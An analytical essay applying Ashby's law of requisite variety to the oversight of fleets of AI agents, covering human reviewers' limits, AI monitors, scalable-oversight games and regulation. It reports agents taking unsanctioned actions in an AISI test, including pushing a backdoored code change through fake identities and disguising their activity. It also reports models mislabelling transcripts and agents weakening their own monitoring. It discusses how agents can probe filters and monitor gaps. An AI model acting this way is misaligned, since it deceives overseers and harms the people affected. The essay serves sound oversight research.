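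## The argument that human institutions cannot regulate fast AI agents

If a population of AI agents could go badly wrong in a minute, no court or ministry could respond in time. Some people who write about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, conclude from Ashby's law that people will lose control of such populations altogether. In full, the argument runs:

1. To hold its essential variables within limits, a regulator needs responses as varied and as quick as the disturbances that matter.
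2. Interacting AI agents produce disturbances that are too varied and too fast for human institutions to sense and answer.
3. Human capacity cannot grow to match.
4. Nothing else makes up the difference.
5. Therefore human institutions will lose control.

One informal version of the argument assumes an AI system that reports truthfully, notices every possible problem and consults a team of people whenever it is unsure. The people can think only so fast, so if the system keeps growing, it eventually asks more questions than they can answer, and they lose control even though the system is cooperating. The team could keep up if the number of important questions stayed constant, but proponents think that would take a lot of luck. In another version, based on the channel form of the law of requisite variety, AI systems become a constant source of disturbance, and people can correct only as much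 of it as they can take in and act on.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on law and economics to reach a milder conclusion. It argues that governing AI agents will take new technical and legal infrastructure, but not that it is impossible. Kolt warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways to control human agents, might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Suppose a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that keeps asking for consent saves the user little work, but if it never asks, the user may not learn what it did until the money is gone.

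The first premise is Ashby's law with a time limit, which the effects of delay justify. It holds as long as "the disturbances that matter" excludes those that buffering absorbs and those the owner is willing to tolerate. The second premise must then cover the same disturbances. If it covers everything the agents do, the conclusion doesn't follow.

The conclusion needs to specify what people lose control of. Chin and colleagues argue that control comes in levels, and that losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. For example, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. People can also lose control of something they care about, such as the food supply, without any machine gaining control of it. This would happen if AI systems disrupted the food supply badly enough, and Chin and colleagues think systems far short of superintelligence could do so.

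### How much the agents do

According to Microsoft (2026), organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, a service for managing them, in the six months after its launch in May. A registered agent may not be running, and one that files expense claims once a month adds little to anyone's workload.

Agents act at rates that vary too much for one figure to be useful. The programs that jammed Anthropic's queue each polled it 108,000 times an hour. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding agent whose permission requests require a developer to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day.

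Some agents also work for long periods without anyone checking on them. In a British government test in July 2026, one agent spent 34 hours on a single scheme that nobody had asked for, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

All this activity produces a lot to read. OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that began as a weekend project in November 2025, had received more than 80,000 sets of code changes by 26 August 2026 (GitHub, 2026). That is between 270 and 300 a day, including changes by people as well as any by agents. Its maintainers have had to rethink how they review code and which contributors they trust.

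Anthropic searched its records for tests in which its models had reached the internet by mistake, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. One person spending five minutes on each would need about 480 working years. No team of people could have read them all in time to be useful, so Anthropic had its model Claude review them. The review found only four incidents serious enough to report, and the company already knew about all four.

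### What fifty reviewers can take in

A rough calculation shows how much depends on what the reviewers are looking for. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each taking 100 actions an hour, and each action produces 500 words of commands, results and reasoning. If a word carries 5 bits, the agents produce 10,000 × 100 × 500 × 5 = 2.5 billion bits an hour.

Suppose the company has 50 reviewers who each read four words a second, which is 20 bits a second or 72,000 an hour. Together they can take in 3.6 million bits an hour. All these figures are assumptions, and the reading rate is generous because it leaves no time for thinking or breaks.

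| What the reviewers have to take in | Bits per hour | Compared with what they can take in |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agents write | 2.5 billion | 700 times as much |
| Which of 16 kinds each action belongs to | 4 million | 1.1 times as much |
| Everything about the actions that nobody can undo, if these are one in 1,000 | 2.5 million | 0.7 times as much |
| Whether each of three fleet-wide totals is in range, once a minute | 180 | 0.00005 times as much |

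In the top row, each agent would need three or four people reading constantly, while in the bottom row one person could do the job in nine seconds an hour. The choice of what to count changes the required reading time by a factor of about 14 million, so a tenfold error in the reading speed would matter little outside the middle two rows.

The lower rows assume that something has already sorted a million actions an hour before the reviewers see any of them. A simple rule can pick out payments and deletions by the command that the agent uses, but it can't easily pick out a harmful change to software, which may look just like a helpful one. The reviewers never see the actions that the rule misses. Fleet-wide totals, such as spending or the amount of data leaving the company, are even easier to collect but miss even more, because an agent could ruin one customer without noticeably changing any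 of them.

Reviewers also need time to judge what they read. If one action in 1,000 is irreversible, the 50 reviewers face 1,000 such actions an hour, so each reviewer gets one every three minutes. Reading 500 words takes about two of those minutes, which leaves about one minute to decide. The agent also has to wait for the decision. If the harm comes from reversible actions that build up within seconds, the reviewers will be too late however little they have to read.

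The second premise is therefore true for an overseer who has to answer for every action, but not for one who only has to keep a few slow-moving totals in range. Most real overseers are somewhere in between. For example, they might have to prevent leaks or fraud, which a single unusual action can cause.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

The argument so far assumes that reviewers understand everything they read. To test how people review requests in practice, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks with its agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

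The study has three limitations. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer would. People who click through requests without reading them also reach the fiftieth sooner, so part of the decline may reflect a larger share of careless testers among the later responses rather than fatigue. And Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated check, which gave it a reason to make manual review look bad. Still, the study would have to be wrong by a very large margin for manual approval to count as reliable oversight.

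In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness, but it does show how little of a regulator's capacity may be in use. Someone who can approve or refuse has what Chin and colleagues call an *intrinsic variety* of 1 bit per request. Their effective variety is much smaller, because the entropy of their answers is only 0.19 bits if they approve 97 per cent of the time.

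Even that overstates their contribution, because in Ashby's entropy formula a response helps only to the extent that it depends on the disturbance. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and a reviewer refuses 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and 3 per cent of the safe ones. Each answer provides about 0.0015 bits of information about whether the command is dangerous. Perfect detection would require 0.081 bits, so the reviewer removes less than 2 per cent of the uncertainty.

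Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed an agent's permission requests or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people may become less able to supervise agents just when agents need more supervision. They call this "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators with little to do except handle rare emergencies, while removing the daily practice that would prepare them.

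People who use AI agents have to do a job and supervise the agent at the same time. Repeated requests make them stop paying attention, and a confident suggestion sways them before they have formed their own view. Experienced developers start to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time, people who hand over a task get less practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it well enough to notice an agent's mistakes.

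Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and the evidence they cite is uneven. Researchers studying automation have documented lapses of attention for decades, and the decline in Anthropic's study is consistent with their findings. The evidence that AI agents cause a lasting loss of skill is newer and more limited. Some of it comes from users' own accounts, and one early finding concerns brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, which is a quite different task from supervising an agent.

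One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents are improving. Their reply shows that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't rule out people learning to do it.

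Their remedies include breaks, shifts, regular practice without AI, and planted errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Anthropic's figures suggest that even if a break restored reviewers completely to how they were at the start of a session, they would catch only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands.

Hiring more reviewers would be of limited help. If each reviewer independently caught 13.6 per cent of unsafe commands, it would take about 15 of them to catch 89 per cent, the share the automated check caught on the same commands. If each also refused 3 per cent of safe commands, and any one refusal was enough to block a command, the 15 would block 37 per cent of the safe ones. The reviewers' judgements probably wouldn't be independent, because a command that looks routine to one may look routine to all of them.

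Asking people different questions looks more promising. Users reject 39 per cent of the same agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for permission. They are clearly reading the plans, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they detect danger, because they may reject a plan for being clumsy. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need it and letting them review related actions together.

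The third premise is therefore strong for people who approve commands one at a time, but weaker for institutions, which can change what they ask people to decide. For example, if a bank can arrange for its staff to see only the loans that could bankrupt it, they don't have to read faster.

### A harmful change that people stopped

An incident in 2026 illustrates how human oversight can work against a capable agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, ran a hacking exercise 122 times to test seven AI models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and used false identities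 to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Reuters (2026) found that a computer science student had helped the maintainer. While looking for projects that might improve his chances of an internship, the student noticed the change and posted a warning. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied with detailed arguments that he was mistaken. He began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly, but held firm after checking with Anthropic's Claude chatbot. The project's creator then rejected the change. Nobody had assigned the student to inspect the project, and he might not have been looking if one of his internship applications had succeeded.

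The agent's speed didn't help it much here. It could write messages faster than any person, but the change could take effect only if the maintainer accepted it, and the maintainer could take as long as they liked. A step that requires human approval slows a fast system to human speed at that point, though it also delays useful changes.

AISI's delay was mostly in detection. The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving one of the test systems, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. A coarse signal was enough to reveal the problem before anyone read what the agents had written, as in the bottom row of the reviewers' table. The signal came late because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

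AISI itself says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A narrow margin matters more when attempts take little effort. If reviewers catch 99 per cent of harmful changes and agents make 100 independent attempts, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one gets through. The security researcher Piergiorgio Ladisa told Reuters that autonomous agents could dramatically increase the scale of such attempts.

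The incident is weak evidence of how often agents behave like this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the models' usual safeguards. Some runs also had faulty instructions that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without exceeding its task. AISI isn't certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### What else could make up the difference

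The fourth premise is the weakest, because buffering, separation and constraint can all reduce what the overseers have to handle. All three played some part in AISI's incident.

A member of the public who suspected that the proposed code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. This was buffering, which would have worked whatever the code did, as long as the code couldn't escape that environment.

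Isolating the agents had mixed results. AISI ran them on virtual machines cut off from its other systems, and none tried to break out. But one agent used the open internet to leave public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left, so runs that were supposed to be separate became connected through a website.

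The four incidents Anthropic found in its search also came from a failure of separation. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. These ordinary mistakes show that nobody should assume a system is isolated because its designer intended it to be. But an engineer can test a connection before the agents start and doesn't need to keep up with them, which is a great advantage for a slow institution.

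An owner can also constrain the agents. Suppose only 1,000 of the imagined company's 10,000 agents had permission to take irreversible actions. Reading everything about those actions would then take four people instead of most of the 50. The company could ban irreversible actions entirely, but then its agents couldn't pay a supplier or send an email.

Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment. Rules that keep a subordinate in line with the organisation's goals usually also limit how the subordinate can respond to the unexpected. If a delivery company dictates every turn, its drivers will follow the route but get stuck when a road closes. AISI faced the same trade-off when it gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. After the incident, it began building finer controls, which it hopes will keep its tests realistic without the same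 risks.

So the law doesn't show that people must lose control. An owner can always reduce the variety of disturbances by restricting the agents, though they will then do less of the work they were meant to do. Whether companies and governments will accept that loss, especially if their competitors don't, depends on incentives, which can't be worked out by counting bits. The argument is much stronger as a warning against giving a large fleet broad permissions and relying on people to catch the mistakes.

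### Agents built on the same model

Most agents run on one of a few underlying models. This might make them easier to regulate because their mistakes would be alike, but it might also cause many agents to make those mistakes at the same time.

Suppose a company has 100 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. On average, one agent fails per day, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the daily pattern of failures has an entropy of about 8.1 bits. If the agents share a flaw that makes all of them fail on the same days, the entropy is only 0.081 bits, and a single response, such as switching them all off, covers every case.

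If the company can absorb up to five failures in a day without serious harm, independent agents will exceed that limit about once in 1,900 days. Agents with the shared flaw will exceed it about once in 100 days, when all 100 fail together. The shared model has cut the variety of the disturbances by a factor of 100 but made the worst ones far larger. This hurts an institution that relies on spare capacity, but suits one that has a good emergency stop and can manage without any of its agents while it fixes the flaw.

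Real agents probably fall between these extremes. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, but its other 34 runs contained none, even though the exercise was much the same. Knowing which model an agent runs on would have helped AISI decide where to look for unsanctioned actions, but it wouldn't have been enough to identify which runs to stop.

Mistakes are more likely to coincide when agents are also in the same situation, as the agents in Anthropic's jammed queue were. A regulator could reduce this risk by staggering the agents' work or by using several models, though with several models it would have to understand more kinds of failure.

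### When the disturbance adapts to the regulator

Unlike a draught, an agent pursuing a goal may look for gaps in the defences against it. In AISI's test, when the student publicly challenged the agent's change, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

The right measure of variety changes when the source of disturbances can adapt. Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways to do some kind of harm, and a filter blocks 99 of them. Against disturbances that arrive at random, the filter fails 1 per cent of the time. An agent that tries one method after another will find the gap after about 50 attempts on average and can then use it every time. A disturbance won't stay rare if an agent is searching for it, so the regulator has to go back to counting every possibility.

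Acting at random can help a regulator when those it regulates know its rule, although it gained the regulator nothing in Ashby's game. If one inspector covers two gates and always stands at the left one, a smuggler who knows this will always use the right one. An inspector who tosses a coin each morning to choose a gate catches about half the smugglers, however well they know the rule. Surprise inspections work in the same way, and so do the planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend for testing reviewers.

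An agent's behaviour can adapt to its overseers without the agent planning to evade them. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which developers treat users' approval as a sign of success and train the next version on it. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will favour summaries that are fluent, confident and easy to skim, and the next users will find problems even harder to notice. They present this as a potential loop, not a measured one. But it requires only a difference between what people approve and what is good for them, and that difference is large when a reviewer misses 86 per cent of dangerous commands.

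Speed matters most when an agent is testing an institution's filter. At one attempt a second, an agent would usually find the gap in under a minute, and an institution that revises its rules every three months would leave it open until the next revision. The institution does better by limiting attempts. If it suspends any agent after three blocked attempts, each agent has only a 3 per cent chance of finding the gap. In a fleet of 10,000, about 300 would still find it, and if agents can share what they learn, as some did in AISI's exercise, the rest could then use it too.

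Each blocked attempt, however, is an error that the institution can see and act on without knowing where the gap is. If it halted the whole fleet after ten blocked attempts, there would be only about a 10 per cent chance that an agent had already got through. The halt would have to be automatic, since ten attempts might take less than a second. The institution would also need some way to distinguish agents probing the filter from agents making honest mistakes, or the fleet would hardly ever run.

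## AI systems as regulators of other AI systems

A machine has to carry out any halt that must happen in under a second. The main proposal for dealing with the shortage of human capacity would give machines a much larger role, with AI systems monitoring and correcting the agents while people set the goals. Some of this already happens. For example, Anthropic's automated check caught 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the company tested it on.

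Ashby's diagram of control shows how the work would be divided:

```
C ───► R ───► environment ───► E
       ▲           ▲
       └──── D ────┘
```

The people who own the agents are the controller (C), and an AI monitor is the regulator (R). The disturbance (D) is anything the agents do that could cause harm. The environment is the company's files, accounts and software, and E stands for the essential variables. The monitor needs information about what the agents do, but the owners only have to give it the target.

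Suppose that once a week the owner of the 10,000 agents in the earlier calculation sets limits on spending, deletions and data leaving the company, choosing each from 16 possible values. These three choices take 12 bits. The monitor allows or blocks a million actions an hour, or 168 million a week. Ashby's thermostat provided the same kind of amplification on a much smaller scale.

### When 12 bits a week are enough

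The owner can send so little only if the monitor faithfully does what the owner wants. Suppose it makes the wrong decision, by the owner's standards, in a fraction *p* of cases, and the mistakes have no pattern. The mistakes are then like noise on Shannon's line. To correct them all, the owner has to send at least this many bits per action:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The last column below assumes that each person can handle 20 bits a second, the rate used earlier for the reviewers.

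| Wrong decisions | Corrections, in bits per hour | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 11,400 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 81,000 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 469,000 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 1 million | 14 |

In the bottom row, correcting the monitor takes as many bits as making every decision without it. The figures are minimums, because they leave out the work of finding the mistakes. Mistakes that follow a pattern take fewer bits to correct. For example, if the monitor wrongly blocks every payment to a new supplier, one instruction can fix all those errors once somebody has noticed them.

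A monitor might also be capable but unfaithful. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put leading models in simulated high-stakes jobs, and in some cases the models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Labelling transcripts is a large part of what an AI monitor does. A false label is worse than an ordinary mistake, because it also corrupts the record that people would use to find the mistake. These experimental scenarios don't show how often monitors would do this in real use.

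### What an AI judge has to be shown

Even a faithful monitor can do harm if it lacks the right information. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) treated an AI judge as a regulator in Ashby's sense and varied the information it received on seven public benchmarks.

In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

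Using a more expensive judge didn't make up for the missing documents. On a test of whether documents support particular claims, three judges scored between 56.5 and 58.7 per cent without the documents, where guessing would score 50, and between 77.5 and 79.5 per cent with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the documents than the cheapest did with them.

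Kumar and colleagues then had two small language models revise their own responses using a judge's reports of what seemed wrong with each one. The models first wrote 1,080 responses to instructions containing 1,664 constraints that a program could check, such as length limits or required keywords. After the revisions, the program counted how many constraints each new version satisfied. The experiment also tested one of the two models on question answering and arithmetic.

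| | Constraints satisfied | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the relevant material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the first task, the judge without the instructions was worse than no judge. Its reports led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331, whereas with no report they fixed 98 and broke 56. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of satisfied constraints fell with each round, from 85 per cent at the start to 73, 71 and then 68 per cent.

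On the same subset, the judge received none, 63 per cent or all of each instruction's constraints. The share of constraints satisfied after revision changed by −0.120, +0.042 and +0.048 respectively, so giving the judge 63 per cent of them was almost as good as giving it all of them. A request to revise, without a report, raised the share by 0.059. Giving the judge every constraint therefore prevented the harm done when it had none, but its report didn't demonstrably improve on the request alone.

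Kumar and colleagues present this comparison as a test of requisite variety and describe a judge that sees only the output as error-controlled. The second description fits only loosely, because a judge that hasn't seen the constraints has no target to measure errors against, as a thermostat does. The constraints are what the user wants, so in Ashby's diagram they pass along the arrow from C to R. The experiment is better evidence that a regulator can do damage when it doesn't receive its target.

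That could easily happen to a company's monitor. In a further test, the judge saw the user's request with the constraints removed, as if they were in a separate policy document. The share of constraints satisfied still fell by 0.080. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) notes that a company may have a capable monitor but lack the logs needed to use it.

### Why accuracy mattered more than bits

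The form of the judge's report made a large difference. The table compares three forms of verdict from a fully informed judge, all on the same 300 responses, with a correct list from the checking program.

| Report | Change in share satisfied | Satisfied constraints wrongly reported as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | +0.036 | None named |
| Judge's list of broken constraints, by type | +0.013 | 60.5% |
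| Judge's criticisms in free text | +0.059 | 51.9% |
| Checking program's list of broken constraints | +0.074 | 1.2% |

A score from 1 to 5 can carry at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and the scores actually had an entropy of 1.56 bits. The judge's list could carry much more information but helped less than the score. A model that receives a false complaint tries to fix something that was already right, and often breaks it. The checking program produced fewer distinct reports than either detailed form of the judge, but it led to the largest gain because its reports were nearly always correct. Ashby's limit on channel capacity still holds, but it applies to the amount of information regardless of whether that information is correct.

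Responding less strongly to a bad judge also helped, much as a lower gain helps a heater that reacts late. When the models acted only on the uninformed judge's most serious complaint, the loss fell from 0.101 to 0.038.

Kumar and colleagues arrived at the explanation based on accuracy partly after the fact, since they had predicted a different ranking on the first task and noticed the ranking by accuracy after that prediction failed. That ranking then held on the other two tasks, but each comparison ranked only three kinds of report, so each had a one-in-six chance of matching by luck. Of the 81 specific predictions they tested, 32 met the standard they had set in advance. The revising models were also small, and a stronger model might ignore more of the false complaints.

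How much a judge with the relevant material improved results depended on which judge was used, but without the material both judges made results worse on all three tasks. With the material, the judge from a second AI company improved all three, by 0.071, 0.157 and 0.057. On one set of answers, a judge given only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source found 98 per cent as many errors as it did with the whole source. A monitor may therefore need to read much less, provided that the selection is reliable.

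### When the agent is more capable than the monitor

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several, including debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how supervision changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games between a "Guard" and a "Houdini", which tries to get past the Guard. They rated each model in both roles on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

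1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half their games, and a player rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins one game in 11. The researchers then estimated how a model's rating in each role depends on its general ability, which they also measured in Elo points. They used these estimates to calculate the chance of successful oversight when the strongest Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability.

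| Game | What the Guard does | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identifies a secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Finds a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI system escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate did best because more capable judges judged better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage, since they were arguing against each other. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the Guard because more capable attackers were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, though they didn't hide their flaws any better.

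In *nested* oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating, both as the overseer (the Guard) and as the model being checked, but the game gives the Guard a 400-point head start. Checking a model 400 points stronger in one step then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard wins each with probability 0.76, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With three steps the chance falls to 56 per cent. If the Guard has no head start, one step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and two steps only 6 per cent. Nesting therefore helps only when the game favours the Guard.

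These games are crude substitutes for real oversight. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and an AI system that can describe an escape may be unable to carry one out. The models are also much less capable than today's, so the exact percentages matter less than the differences between the games. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes similar results from earlier research, where weak models could judge stronger ones in some conditions but failed when the gap in ability was too large.

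### Shared blind spots

An owner can close the gap by using the same model for the monitor and the agents, but the monitor may then miss the same things the agents do. Suppose one monitor misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands. Adding a second monitor with the same miss rate reduces this to 1.2 per cent if their misses are independent, but does not reduce it at all if both miss the same commands.

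Using a model from another company may help when the blind spot comes from training. It won't help when the blind spot comes from what the monitors are given, as when the two companies' judges both did harm without the relevant material. A different kind of checker is a stronger remedy. Kumar and colleagues tested a small program that doesn't generate text and only checks whether each statement follows from a source. In one set of answers, it found 92.7 per cent of the marked errors, compared with 91.5 per cent for a language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it also flagged 92 per cent of correct summaries, which reword their sources. Such a checker is useful alongside a language model on the tasks it suits. The general security monitoring that exposed the agents in AISI's exercise was also a different kind of checker.

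### Who watches the monitor?

An AI monitor can fail like any other machine, so it needs a regulator, and that regulator needs one too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, raises this problem by quoting Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards themselves.

The framework gives the monitor less authority than the person it learns from. When the rules don't settle a case, a responsible person decides, and the monitor trains on those decisions. It can then refuse an action, narrow it or require further approval at machine speed, but it can't approve an action. If the person consistently approves a certain kind of action, the monitor can propose a rule that allows such actions from then on, and the person has to approve that rule once.

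This limits the damage from a monitor that refuses too much, because a refusal is usually easier to reverse than a harmful action. The proposed rules are the weak point because approving one can allow thousands of later actions, so the person needs to examine each one much more carefully than people examine ordinary permission requests.

The regress also matters less if each level has less to do than the one below. For example, an owner could have one person test a monitor that makes a million decisions an hour by planting 100 dangerous commands a day and counting how many it catches, without rechecking all its decisions. A monitor that catches 89 per cent will usually catch between 83 and 95 of them, so a fall to 70 would be noticeable the same day.

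The test stops working if the monitor can tell planted commands from real ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In the same report, Claude, one of the company's own models, reviews the risk assessment. This review may catch errors, but it can't settle whether Claude is trustworthy, because the value of the review depends on Claude's trustworthiness.

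The arrangement of the levels also matters. If three overseers each work 90 per cent of the time, and each depends on the one before, the chain works only 73 per cent of the time. If all three check the same action independently, and any one can stop it, only one harmful action in 1,000 gets through. The regress argument is a much more serious problem for the chain. But independent overseers need separate access to the evidence, and handling three sets of false alarms may be expensive.

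### Can people still choose the target?

A monitor that works well could make its owners worse at setting goals. Owners who look only at the essential variables would see a flat record, as with Ashby's better water bath, and learn little about what the agents were attempting or how the monitor was stopping them. When conditions changed, the owners might not know enough to choose a sensible new target. This would add to the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues expect among people who supervise agents.

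People often set goals without knowing how to achieve them. Airline passengers, for example, choose a destination without knowing how to fly there, but they can tell whether they have arrived. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have yet to agree on how to tell whether more capable AI systems would work against human control. An owner who wants agents that won't do this therefore has no agreed way to measure whether that goal has been met.

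*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* proposes agents with a fast loop that keeps them to their current goal and a slow loop that revises the goal after repeated failures. The slow loop might reformulate the goal on its own or refer the question to a person. In Ashby's terms, an agent that reformulates its own goal has taken over part of C's job of setting the target. If people want to keep setting the target, the slow loop has to refer such changes to them.

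Kumar and colleagues give a practical reason for not letting a monitor set its own target. A judge that decides for itself what counts as a defect can improve its accuracy by reporting almost none. But stating the target isn't always enough. When they told the judge to check whether a response satisfied every constraint, instead of whether it was good, its false alarm rate on satisfied constraints fell from 55 to 41 per cent, but the revised responses were no better.

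Owners can protect their knowledge by inspecting the monitor's activity as well as its results, as the heater's record shows disturbances that the water temperature doesn't. For instance, they could study a random sample of blocked actions each week. That would take more of their time than sending 12 bits, so C's channel can't safely be as narrow as the diagram allows.

### How far outsiders trust monitoring now

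METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, has reviewed how AI companies assess these risks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

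Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. Models' limited ability is a poor long-term substitute for good monitoring, because new models are more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more private information. METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but it also thought that the July models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

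Monitoring is also incomplete. METR estimated that only about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If harmful actions were spread evenly across all traffic, a monitor that caught 89 per cent of those in eligible traffic would catch between 67 and 84 per cent overall. An agent that knew where the gaps were could avoid detection much more often than this. METR also found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes. OpenAI has also reported cases in which its agents weakened their own monitoring.

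So far, agents have been fairly bad at hiding what they do. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the agents' written reasoning. He argues that companies should protect the systems that record and display this evidence as carefully as other critical security systems, because a monitor is useless if an agent can alter the evidence the monitor reads.

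How quickly a harmful run is stopped depends on more than the monitor's speed. In a case that Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. A faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes. Letting the monitor stop runs by itself could have saved far more time, but it would also stop some harmless runs.

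## Where AI rules act before harm and where they act after it

OpenAI took almost three hours to stop the run in Rein's example, even though it owned the agent and had a monitor on it. A government usually hears about a harmful run much later, from somebody else, and can use only the powers that a law gives it. Like other regulators, it has some rules that act on causes, such as a required test before a model's release, and others that act on errors, such as a duty to report incidents.

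Two American plans act on the causes of harm. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Either plan would give people time to look for dangers before the model could do much damage.

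The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 include error-controlled duties, which apply after something has gone wrong. Under the EU's rules, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

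Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. They can act before harm occurs, by rejecting a proposed decision, or after it has begun, by pressing a stop button when they notice a run of strange decisions.

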